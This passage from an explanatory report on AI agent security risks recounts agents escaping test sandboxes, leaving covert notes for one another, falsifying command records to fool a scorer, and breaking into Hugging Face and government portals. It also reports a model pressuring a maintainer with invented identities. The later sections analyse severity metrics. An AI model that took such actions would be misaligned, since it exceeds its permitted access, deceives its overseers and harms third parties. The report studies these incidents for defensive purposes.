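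The stolen data contained more credentials. Google found that the attacker searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, found 104 of its access tokens in the data and replaced them, though it saw no suspicious activity involving them. Salesloft and Salesforce shut off Drift's access centrally on 20 August, but they could not cancel the passwords that customers' staff had typed into support records, so each customer had to find and replace its own.

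### False records

A compromised agent can also leave a false record in a database or in memory that several agents share. Once the false bank details from the earlier example are in the supplier register, an employee may copy them into a contract, and there may be no sign that they came from a fraudulent email. Security companies regularly scan public packages for malware, but no outside group does similar checks on an organisation's private records.

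An assistant can also carry false information into unrelated work. Cycode cites research in which hidden instructions caused Google's Gemini to save false long-term memories, which then influenced later conversations. The company warns that the effect may appear weeks after the original session, but does not say how often the attack succeeds.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Wei Zou and colleagues, describes an attack on retrieval systems, which look up stored passages that resemble a question and add them to the model's input. The researchers chose a set of questions and a false answer to each. For each question, they added five malicious passages to a database of millions of texts, and the model gave the chosen false answer about 90% of the time.

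Each malicious passage had to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it had to lead the model to the false answer. The size of the database gave little protection because most of its texts had nothing to do with the question. The system retrieved only five passages in the standard set-up, so the malicious ones could crowd out everything else.

The experiment used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at noticing contradictions. It also measured answers, not actions. The researchers placed the passages in the database themselves, so the 90% figure doesn't reflect how likely an attacker is to get an agent to write them. But once such passages are in a shared database, agents that were never compromised can read them and repeat the false answer, even long after the deployer has switched off the agent that stored it.

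Deleting the original record may not remove the error, because other agents may already have used the record in their own summaries, reports or memories, which a later search can return. If several of these repeat the same mistake, they may look like independent confirmation.

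## When agents enter other organisations' systems without an attacker

Criminals released the package worms and stole the Drift tokens, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's live systems without anyone directing them to. OpenAI was testing the agents on its own computers when they entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

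Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the events from the victim's side and was written before anyone knew whose agents were involved. OpenAI later reconstructed the events in a technical report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact confidential material. The three investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

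### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software security flaws. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes meant to have no internet access, and it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full capabilities. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Others ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and these agents did most of the damage.

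OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Many agents soon got the flag anyway by working out how the test generates it. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had found the flag by the intended method. They spent days looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

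*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who thought that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR concludes that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. METR's explanation seems better supported, because METR could read the agents' recorded reasoning, and many agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution to steal. OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, and some may have been looking for both solutions and clues about the scorer.

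### The shared package service

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet. Many of the agents used the same credential, and the service did not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could leave notes for others without exploiting any flaw. At first the notes were files. After OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, agents put their messages in folder names.

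The agents escaped their isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in this service, which could reach the internet when they could not.

Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the message board. METR found that over 90% of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. That rate is not comparable to the infection rates in the laboratory experiments, because most agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board.

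The board let agents do things none could have done alone. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results.

Agents also set aside their reservations in response to messages from peers. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. No outsider had written the message, but it worked much like a prompt injection, so it was hard to distinguish a hijacked agent from a misbehaving one in this case. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

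The agents also learned to falsify their own records. In at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The falsifications METR found were small tests aimed at deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR believed it was reading the authoritative transcripts. The service's logs may therefore differ in places from the commands the agents chose, and METR cannot rule out falsifications it missed.

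### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. It confirmed that they gave write access to the platform, then posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's software disclosed some of its own credentials while processing it. Later that day, the agents got the same software to run their commands. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker (a process that handles datasets) to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

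By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 production workers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with security tests.

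Agents altered a private source repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request was closed without a merge. A harmful change in released code could have reached Hugging Face's users in the same way as the altered npm packages, but Hugging Face checked its published packages and found them clean.

The agents used an account and an application whose owners had no part in OpenAI's test. The account was at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents got into it with a credential exposed on the internet, and stored stolen credentials and attack code there from 9 to 13 July. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open on the internet without a password, and launched part of the attack from it. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

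Hugging Face could not tell that the intrusion was a test gone wrong. It reported the intrusion to the police as an attack by an unknown party, and guessed that the agents ran on either a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an unrestricted open model. Its staff tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

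### The warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble for almost two months before it connected its agents with Hugging Face. The table combines the dates from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the package service | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | A team noticed such activity at about this time |
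| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service and scanned the internal network | Traced an alert to the ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline and revoked credentials |
| 7–8 July | Created a new message board and regained internet access | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
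| 16–17 July | Were still targeting OpenAI's own research systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and recognised the link |

The response on 27 June is the easiest to criticise. The responders had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, yet the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Stopping it would have prevented the outage a week later. But it might not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI closed the flaw those agents were using, and the agents in the July run found another.

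The restart on 7 July looks like the more damaging decision. OpenAI had fixed the known flaw, removed the shared credential from new work and reported the problem to Artifactory's developer. Rebuilding the package service also happened to erase the message board. But nobody had established why agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating, and they had a new board a day later. The research model had been in training while notes and unintended internet access helped agents finish tasks. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of its training runs, and rebuilding the package service did not address that tendency.

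People inside the company had the necessary information by then. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders saw it again on 27 June. OpenAI writes that its significance was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July, and that some early signals should have triggered action sooner.

OpenAI had also chosen not to extend its monitoring to these tests, although a second model was checking the recorded reasoning of agents in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that claim after studying the incident closely, which probably makes the monitors look better than they are. The alert of 27 June also shows that a working alarm may not be enough.

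The intrusion ended on 13 July because Hugging Face cut off access. Many of the agents' runs had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover. OpenAI did nothing to end the intrusion. It linked the agents to the intrusion a week later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their stored files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

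The delay harmed OpenAI too. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model came across a signing key and tools that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache. They used these to regain administrator access to the service, and reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems in the same run. As with the poisoned files in the previous section, other agents could use the material even if the agents that left it were no longer running.

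### Other organisations

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that a review of its models' past activity led OpenAI to notify dozens of other organisations. In some cases, agents had got past access controls or used exposed credentials. In others, they had only posted text on websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". This spam can still alter information people rely on, and somebody has to clean it up.

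A German wiki was among the sites affected. Wikis are easily harmed this way because they let visitors edit their pages. An agent can use one as a notepad without a stolen password, and readers may mistake its notes for the site's own content.

In September, OpenAI added that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI also removed user images from hosting sites. The agents therefore affected people whose data they handled, as well as the owners of the websites they visited.

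The Australian Medicare case shows that even an ordinary task can lead an agent into another organisation's systems. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that in June, during training, an experimental model had to find how much public money the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When the model did not find the figures where it looked, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government data portal, ran commands on it, and downloaded internal files and credentials. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records.

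OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. The number of affected Australian bodies rose from four to five on 4 October, when the National Parks and Wildlife Service in New South Wales was added. A model had used altered queries there to infer details of a database that were not meant to be public.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The research lab Transluce thought the attempts resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them. The Canadian government saw no sign of a compromise.

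The total depends on what counts as an incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. The article cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replies in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

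### Tests at other developers

Other developers have had incidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Its model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents involving misconfigured tests.

A misconfigured test lets an agent reach real systems that the testers meant to keep off limits. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which broke through a barrier, the agent may never encounter one. Its behaviour is less alarming because it may be attacking what it was told to attack, but that makes no difference to the organisation whose systems it enters.

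Confusion about what is real does not explain every case. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. After its first attempts failed, the model tried to get malware into a real code repository on GitHub and invented identities to pressure the repository's maintainer. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found that the model was "very difficult to shift" from this course, even after Anthropic told it the developers were real. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

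The institute found unsanctioned live actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, a true rate of about 4% to 15% would be consistent with that result. The behaviour recurred across runs, but its rate could be very different in another test or with another model.

An agent can cause harm without any hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and claimed that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, so the effect was negligible. But no access control would have stopped the agent, because it used the form as any visitor could.

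The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or falsified results. These cases are enough to rule out a fault peculiar to OpenAI, but the rate of such incidents cannot be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many runs went without incident or how many incidents went unreported.

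### How much applies to ordinary deployments

The Hugging Face intrusion happened under unusual conditions, so it does not represent the typical risk of using an AI agent. The agents had been assigned to hack something, OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards, and the main model was an unusually persistent, unreleased prototype. The agents could use far more computing power than customers can buy, and more than a fifth of their tasks may have been impossible. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products.

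That is a large reduction, but it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and even a small rate can matter across many runs. Suppose an agent without safeguards would tamper with an outside system in one run in 100. A hundredfold reduction leaves one in 10,000, so a company that starts 10,000 runs a day should expect about one such run a day. The starting rate is invented, and the real rate for routine office work is probably much lower.

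The offensive nature of the test does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some were working on tasks that did not call for hacking. The note-writing began in May with agents that could not reach a protein database. A few days earlier, another agent had attacked the package service because it could not open the links in a spreadsheet task. The Medicare agent was looking up public spending. In each case, an agent could not get the information it needed and looked for another way to get it, much like the PocketOS agent that hit a credential mismatch and found a token in an unrelated file.

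Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model, also used the message board and repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face. One of these agents copied private data into a public dataset. Like the agents running on the unreleased model, they lacked their usual safeguards, so this is evidence of what the model can do, not of how often it would do it for a customer.

Ordinary agents are in one respect more dangerous than those in OpenAI's test, because they need far less skill to do harm. The test agents started with access to almost nothing and had to find previously unknown flaws to get out. A company's agent usually starts with an internet connection and working credentials, because it needs them to be useful.

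The conditions that let the incident grow are also common. The Australian Signals Directorate has warned that companies let several agents share a key because it is convenient. Many agents that cannot browse the web can still reach a package service or cache that has web access. A shared cache also connected Cline's sorting agent to Cline's release workflow. Reid and colleagues found that few firms deliberately link their agents, but the agents in this incident became linked without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

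The slow escalation may be partly specific to security testing, where the agents' job is hacking and an alarm about network scanning is easy to dismiss. The same alarm from an agent that processes invoices should worry anyone who sees it. But OpenAI had on-call responders, detailed logs and a good understanding of its own models, and many deployers have none of these.

Better procedures have not entirely solved the problem at OpenAI. Since the incident, its responders are expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, according to the California complaint, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

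## How severe the consequences can be

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police did no lasting harm, while the agents that entered Hugging Face downloaded private code and ran commands on production systems. In both cases, an agent acted on a third party's system during an exercise its developer had set up. An incident's severity depends on the kind of harm, how much the agent can reach, whether anyone can reverse the effect, how long it goes unnoticed, and whether the harm reaches other organisations or physical equipment.

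### What makes an incident severe

Security specialists usually distinguish loss of confidentiality (outsiders see private data), integrity (data becomes wrong) and availability (a service stops). One fault can cause all three. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small flaw makes a group of agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until they overload their computers. Some agents then invent outputs, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which compromises another agent and gains access to sensitive documents.

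Nagaraj and Lee argue that these harms have no common unit, because there is no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record into dollars or into a breach of the rules. A company that wants to compare risks may have to choose a rate anyway, but the total will then depend on that choice.

The blast radius includes access that an agent has never used. Nagaraj and Lee compare this access to an unused credit line. Borrowers in trouble tend to draw on their credit before they default, so banks count part of the unused amount as money at risk. An agent under attack may likewise use permissions that its ordinary work never required, as the PocketOS agent did even without an attacker.

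Whether an action can be undone depends on the surrounding systems as well as on the action itself. The PocketOS deletion would have been easy to undo if the interface the agent used had imposed the same delay as Railway's dashboard.

Fast detection matters most when harm accumulates over time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alert could hardly have arrived in time. The attackers who stole the Drift tokens exported data for at least ten days, and cutting them off after one day would have protected many of the victims. An action that does little damage itself can also delay detection. Deleting firewall logs, for example, removes evidence that investigators would need to find the next intrusion.

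*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale that accounts for several of these factors. It grades the worst action an agent took, from L0, where the agent did only what the user asked or refused the attacker's instruction, to L6, where its actions became more serious step by step. In the paper's example of L6, an agent sends data to an outside address and then deletes the record of the message. The grade depends on the privileges the agent used, whether it acted outside its scope and whether the effect could be reversed. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for hijacking attacks, one defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let an agent leak data beyond its scope.

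Harm to another organisation is harder to contain because, as Reid and colleagues point out, some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. The consequences can be even more severe when physical systems are involved. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and hospitals, where a failure can threaten public safety.

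### From nuisance to systemic failure

The table places incidents by the harm they are known to have caused, not by what might have happened.

| Level | What happens | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Contained nuisance | Nobody suffers lasting harm | The false tip to the Philadelphia police, which never reached investigators |
| Recoverable damage | One organisation loses data or a service and gets it back | The database that Replit's agent deleted, which a rollback restored |
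| Disruption to customers | People who rely on the deployer lose a service for a time | The PocketOS deletion, which left car rental staff unable to find bookings |
| Intrusion into another organisation | An agent enters the systems of an organisation that did not deploy it | The Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents downloaded four private code repositories |
| Harm to many organisations | One failure spreads through a shared supplier or component | The Drift theft, which may have affected more than 700 organisations |
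| Failure of an essential service | People lose power, water or medical care, or suffer physical harm | Scenarios only |
| Systemic failure | Many organisations fail together and the rest cannot absorb the losses | Scenarios only |

The Drift case is the least certain placement, because the thieves used a chat agent's credentials but the agent did nothing wrong. If only agents that took harmful actions count, this level has no well-documented case. OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour, but those were separate incidents, many of them minor. Cline's altered package was downloaded about 4,000 times, but nobody has established that a hijacked agent was involved.

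EchoLeak is missing because it was a demonstration with no known victims, and the altered Amazon Q extension is missing because its malicious code never worked. Both could have caused serious harm and would rank much higher than the false police tip in a table of potential severity.

The levels mainly measure how far harm spreads, so an incident at a lower level can do more damage than one at a higher level. A small company that permanently loses its only customer database may have to close, even if the harm doesn't spread to anyone else's systems.

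### Expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower will default by the share of the debt it would then lose and by the amount outstanding. For an agent, the corresponding formula is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius.

Suppose a company's agent takes one harmful action a month, which exposes every record the agent can reach and costs the company $50 per record. If the agent can reach 200 records, the expected cost is 1 × $50 × 200, or $10,000 a month. If it can reach 20,000 records, the expected cost is $1 million a month. Halving the number of harmful actions would only reduce these costs to $5,000 and $500,000.

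Reducing the agent's access from 20,000 records to 200 cuts the cost by 99%. To save as much by preventing attacks, the company would have to stop 99 of every 100. The formula gives the factors equal weight, but a deployer can often narrow an agent's access a hundredfold and can rarely reduce attacks by as much. Better models can help considerably, as Anthropic's coding test showed, but the deployer has to wait for the developer to build them.

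The probability of at least one harmful action depends on how long the agent works without a check. Let *h* be the probability that any one step is harmful. By the same formula as for repeated injections, with steps in place of attempts, an *h* of 0.4% gives a 4.7% chance of at least one harmful action over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Under this formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability when *h* is small, although Nagaraj and Lee write that it more than doubles.

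Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − *ψ*, where *ψ* is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of repairing the damage once detected. If a company detects half of all harmful actions in time and can repair the damage from 80% of those, *ψ* is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the expected cost of a $10,000 harm falls to $6,000. If an attacker already has the company's data, the chance of repair is zero, so *ψ* is zero even if the company detects every theft.

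The three factors also tend to worsen together. An attacker who hijacks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, may suppress the alerts that would reveal them, and looks for further access. Nagaraj and Lee simulate a customer operations agent that is attacked in 3% of its sessions. An attack raises *h* for financial harm from 0.4% to 18%, lowers *ψ* from 0.85 to 0.25 and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Over 12 steps, the formula gives an attacked session about 240 times the expected harm of an ordinary one.

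A company could easily underestimate its expected loss by estimating the average of each factor separately and multiplying the averages. In the simulation, this method gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775. Each separate average is correct, but multiplying them doesn't account for the bad values occurring in the same sessions.

### Why an average hides rare disasters

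Even a correct average can hide the risk of a rare, severe loss. Suppose one agent costs its deployer $10,000 every month. A second agent usually costs nothing, but each month it has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. Both have an expected cost of $10,000 a month. The second agent has an 89% chance of going ten years without a loss, so a deployer relying on its records would probably conclude that it costs nothing to run.

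A high percentile may not show the danger either. The second agent costs nothing in 99.9% of months, so the 99th percentile of its monthly cost is zero. Nagaraj and Lee prefer expected shortfall, the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. The $10 million loss occurs in one-tenth of the second agent's worst 1% of months, so its expected shortfall is $1 million. The first agent's expected shortfall is $10,000.

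In the simulation, one session in 1,000 costs more than about $373,000, or 210 times the average. Of the costliest 1% of sessions, 98% involve an attack. A company that tested such an agent without attacking it would see almost none of the worst outcomes, even in a long trial.

These parameters are also illustrative, so the figure of 210 doesn't describe any actual agent. But attackers do tend to make several things worse at once, so the reason for the gap between the average and the worst cases applies beyond this example.

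### When many agents fail together

In a common-cause failure, many agents fail together because they share a model, tool or supplier. This can happen even when the branching number is zero, meaning that no agent compromises any other.

Pooling risks normally makes losses more predictable. An insurer with 10,000 customers can estimate its yearly claims well because house fires are mostly unrelated, but the estimate fails if one earthquake damages all the houses. An AI agent's loss can also have an individual part, such as a mistake on one invoice, and a shared part, such as a faulty model update. The individual parts average out over a large group of agents, but the shared part doesn't because it affects all the agents at the same time.

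Suppose a fault shared by all of a company's agents has a 0.5% chance of occurring in any month and costs $10,000 per agent. The fault then occurs in half of the worst 1% of months, so the average shared loss over those months is $5,000 per agent. That figure is the same for any number of agents, but the company's average total loss in those months rises from $50,000 with ten agents to $50 million with 10,000.

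Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. Let *M* be the shared loss per agent, *p* the probability of the fault, and *a* the share of outcomes that counts as the worst, such as 1%. If *p* is no larger than *a*, the shared part of the expected shortfall per agent settles at

*Mp*/*a*

as the number of agents grows. Adding more agents can't push it lower.

In their simulation, covering all but the worst 1% of outcomes takes $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent for 256 agents on the same model. The same-model group still benefits from its size because individual errors partly cancel out, but shared errors remain.

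Having one agent check another's work gives less protection if both run on the same model, because their judgements are less likely to be independent. An invoice that deceives the agent preparing a payment may also deceive the agent approving it. The company's records would then show that both agents had accepted the invoice.

An attacker has more reason to look for flaws in a widely used model. Finding a flaw may take the same effort whether ten agents use the model or 10,000, but the attacker could gain much more from 10,000. A large group of identical agents can therefore be more likely to suffer a shared failure, which would also do more damage.

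Using several models reduces this risk, but the additional models may be less reliable. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on a model with a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables all of them. The expected number of disabled agents is ten a year. If the company moves half of the agents to a weaker model with a 5% chance of such a fault, the expected number triples to 30. But if the faults are independent, the chance of losing all 1,000 agents in the same year falls from 1% to 0.05%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose every agent than to lose half.

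Agents that run on different models may still share a tool, a data source or a cloud provider. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with different models and unrelated faults can fail together if they copy one another more under stress. Using different models doesn't address that problem, because it comes from how the agents respond to each other.

### Finance and critical infrastructure

The financial system can usually absorb the failure of one firm because other firms are not in trouble at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee worry that many firms may get into trouble at once if their agents depend on the same model. They discuss a supplier shared by many institutions, agents that settle payments between banks, and trading programs that react in the same way.

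OWASP describes a hypothetical trading agent that misreads an instruction and starts making risky trades. It keeps trading after software commands to stop, so staff have to disconnect it from the network by hand. The damage falls mainly on one firm, but if many firms' agents misread the same news and sold the same assets, prices could fall enough to harm firms that used no agents. The sales might happen too fast for people at any one firm to recognise the pattern.

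Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which the company that runs an electricity grid's transmission lines uses an AI assistant for handling incidents and planning maintenance. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's sources, perhaps a manual or a model update. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The human operator is tired, short of time and facing many alarms, so they accept it.

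In this scenario, the compromised assistant has no direct control over the equipment, but a person trusts its false output and acts on it. The action changes protection settings or other assumptions about the grid and puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. Keeping a person in charge of the switches is therefore not enough by itself to prevent the harm.

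A corrupted update to an AI component used by several infrastructure operators could mislead them all at once, so that they fail together even if their own systems are unconnected. Each failure could then spread to other infrastructure through shared data, services or equipment, in what Thapa and colleagues call a cross-system cascade.

Infrastructure is also harder to pause than an office system. Its operators must keep services running, often with old equipment and little time for testing. They may be able to switch off a suspect agent easily, but shutting down the pumps or power lines it has affected may cause the harm they are trying to avoid.

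Evidence about these upper levels is sparse. Thapa and colleagues present the grid case as an illustration and describe their method as a qualitative synthesis, so their work can't show how often such failures would happen. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations can't show this either. The scenarios describe plausible routes to a disaster, and the lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance because agents have only recently been used in this way.

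### Whether detection can replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, detecting it and trying to reverse it "cannot work", regardless of how much a company spends. They argue that only prevention can work, by which they mean making the harmful action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to make irrevocable payments.

In their example, a company will accept an average financial loss of $2,500 over the worst 1% of sessions. An irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000, and under the worst attack they consider, it happens in about 0.59% of sessions. These sessions make up more than half of the worst 1%, so the average loss over the worst 1% must be at least

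$50,000 × 0.0059/0.01,

or about $30,000. This is roughly 12 times what the company will accept.

The proof assumes that detection and review have no effect on irreversible actions, so only prevention can lower the $30,000. This conclusion is valid, but most of it is already in the assumption. The proof does add a quick way to calculate whether prevention is necessary, using only the size of the harm, its probability and the company's limit.

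The assumption doesn't hold for every agent. If a person must approve each payment, a careful reviewer can stop a fraudulent one before the money is sent and becomes unrecoverable. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge in their limitations that if review blocks such an action with probability *q*, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − *q*, and review can partly replace prevention.

In this example, review would have to block about 92% of irreversible transfers to bring the minimum loss below $2,500. But most of these transfers cost more than the $50,000 minimum, and in the simulation they produce an average loss of about $148,000 over the worst 1% of sessions. To bring that average below $2,500, review would have to block about 98% of them.

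Another of their simulations drops the assumption and lets review block irreversible actions. At best, review reduces the chance of an unblocked catastrophe to about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, so a company with a million sessions a year would still suffer about 660 catastrophes annually. This seems a better argument for prevention than the theorem, because it shows that review can fall short at high volume even when it works.

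The dispute is partly about words. One could call an approval step before a payment either review or prevention, but an alarm after the payment clearly isn't prevention. A delay before deletion is even harder to classify, because it makes an otherwise irreversible action temporarily reversible.

Detecting a harmful action after it happens can also prevent later irreversible ones. Suppose a hijacked agent can reach 20,000 customer records and copies 200 an hour to an outsider. The company can't recall the records once they are sent, but it loses only 200 if it notices after one hour, compared with all 20,000 if it notices after 100 hours. At $50 a record, noticing earlier saves $990,000. The theorem deals with the loss in one session, so it doesn't count this benefit.

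An irreversible action may cause a loss that can still be compensated. Nagaraj and Lee say that a bank's reserves can't remedy irreversible harm, and list an irrevocable payment as an example. The bank can't recall the payment, but it can replace the missing money from its reserves. Their argument applies better to a leaked medical file, since money can't make the file private again.

According to the paper, which is preliminary, the clean result must be defended for each system separately. The paper does establish that an alarm cannot help when a single harmful action finishes before anyone can respond and nobody can undo it or compensate for it. How many of an agent's possible actions fit that description depends on what its deployer allows it to do.

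### Scoring agent vulnerabilities

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that CVSS doesn't measure how easily someone can hijack an agent through instructions, or how much more dangerous agent skills become when combined, as Willison's three capabilities do.

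OWASP's AIVSS project has developed a separate system for agents. According to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, version 0.8 came out in March 2026. It starts with the CVSS score and adds to it if the agent has features that could make the flaw more dangerous, such as the ability to alter its own code. The formula is

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F* × *T*) × *M*.

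*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the agent's total score on ten features, as a fraction of the maximum. *T* reflects how far attacks on the flaw have progressed, and *M* reflects the protection already in place.

The security vendor Spektion works through an example using a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0. The agent scores 7 out of 10 for its features, so *F* is 0.70. Someone has shown that an attack is possible, which makes *T* 0.97, and partial protection makes *M* 0.83. The agent's features add 4.0 × 0.70 × 0.97, or about 2.7 points, for a total of 8.7. Multiplying by 0.83 gives a final score of 7.2, which counts as high.

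An earlier version, 0.5, averaged the CVSS score and the agent's features before applying the multipliers. With the same inputs, that method gives 6.5 × 0.97 × 0.83, or 5.2. Averaging could also make a flaw look less serious because it was in an agent. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used version 0.5, which turned a CVSS score of 8.9 into an AIVSS score of 6.3. In version 0.8, the agent's features can only raise the score, though existing protection can still lower it.

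Different problems can also produce the same final score. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7.2, no dangerous agent features and no protection would score 7.2, the same as Spektion's example. A team with that flaw needs to fix an ordinary software flaw, while the team in Spektion's example has a moderate flaw in a powerful agent and might gain more by restricting the agent. The formula also mixes severity with likelihood, because *T* rises as attacks on a flaw become more advanced.

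None of the four inputs is a count of records, money or customers. Two companies could use the same agent with the same flaw and get the same score, even if one company's agent can reach 200 records and the other's can reach 20,000. Their expected losses would differ a hundredfold. The points also don't represent equal amounts of harm, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4. OWASP's document includes a statistical caveat about treating rankings as measurements.

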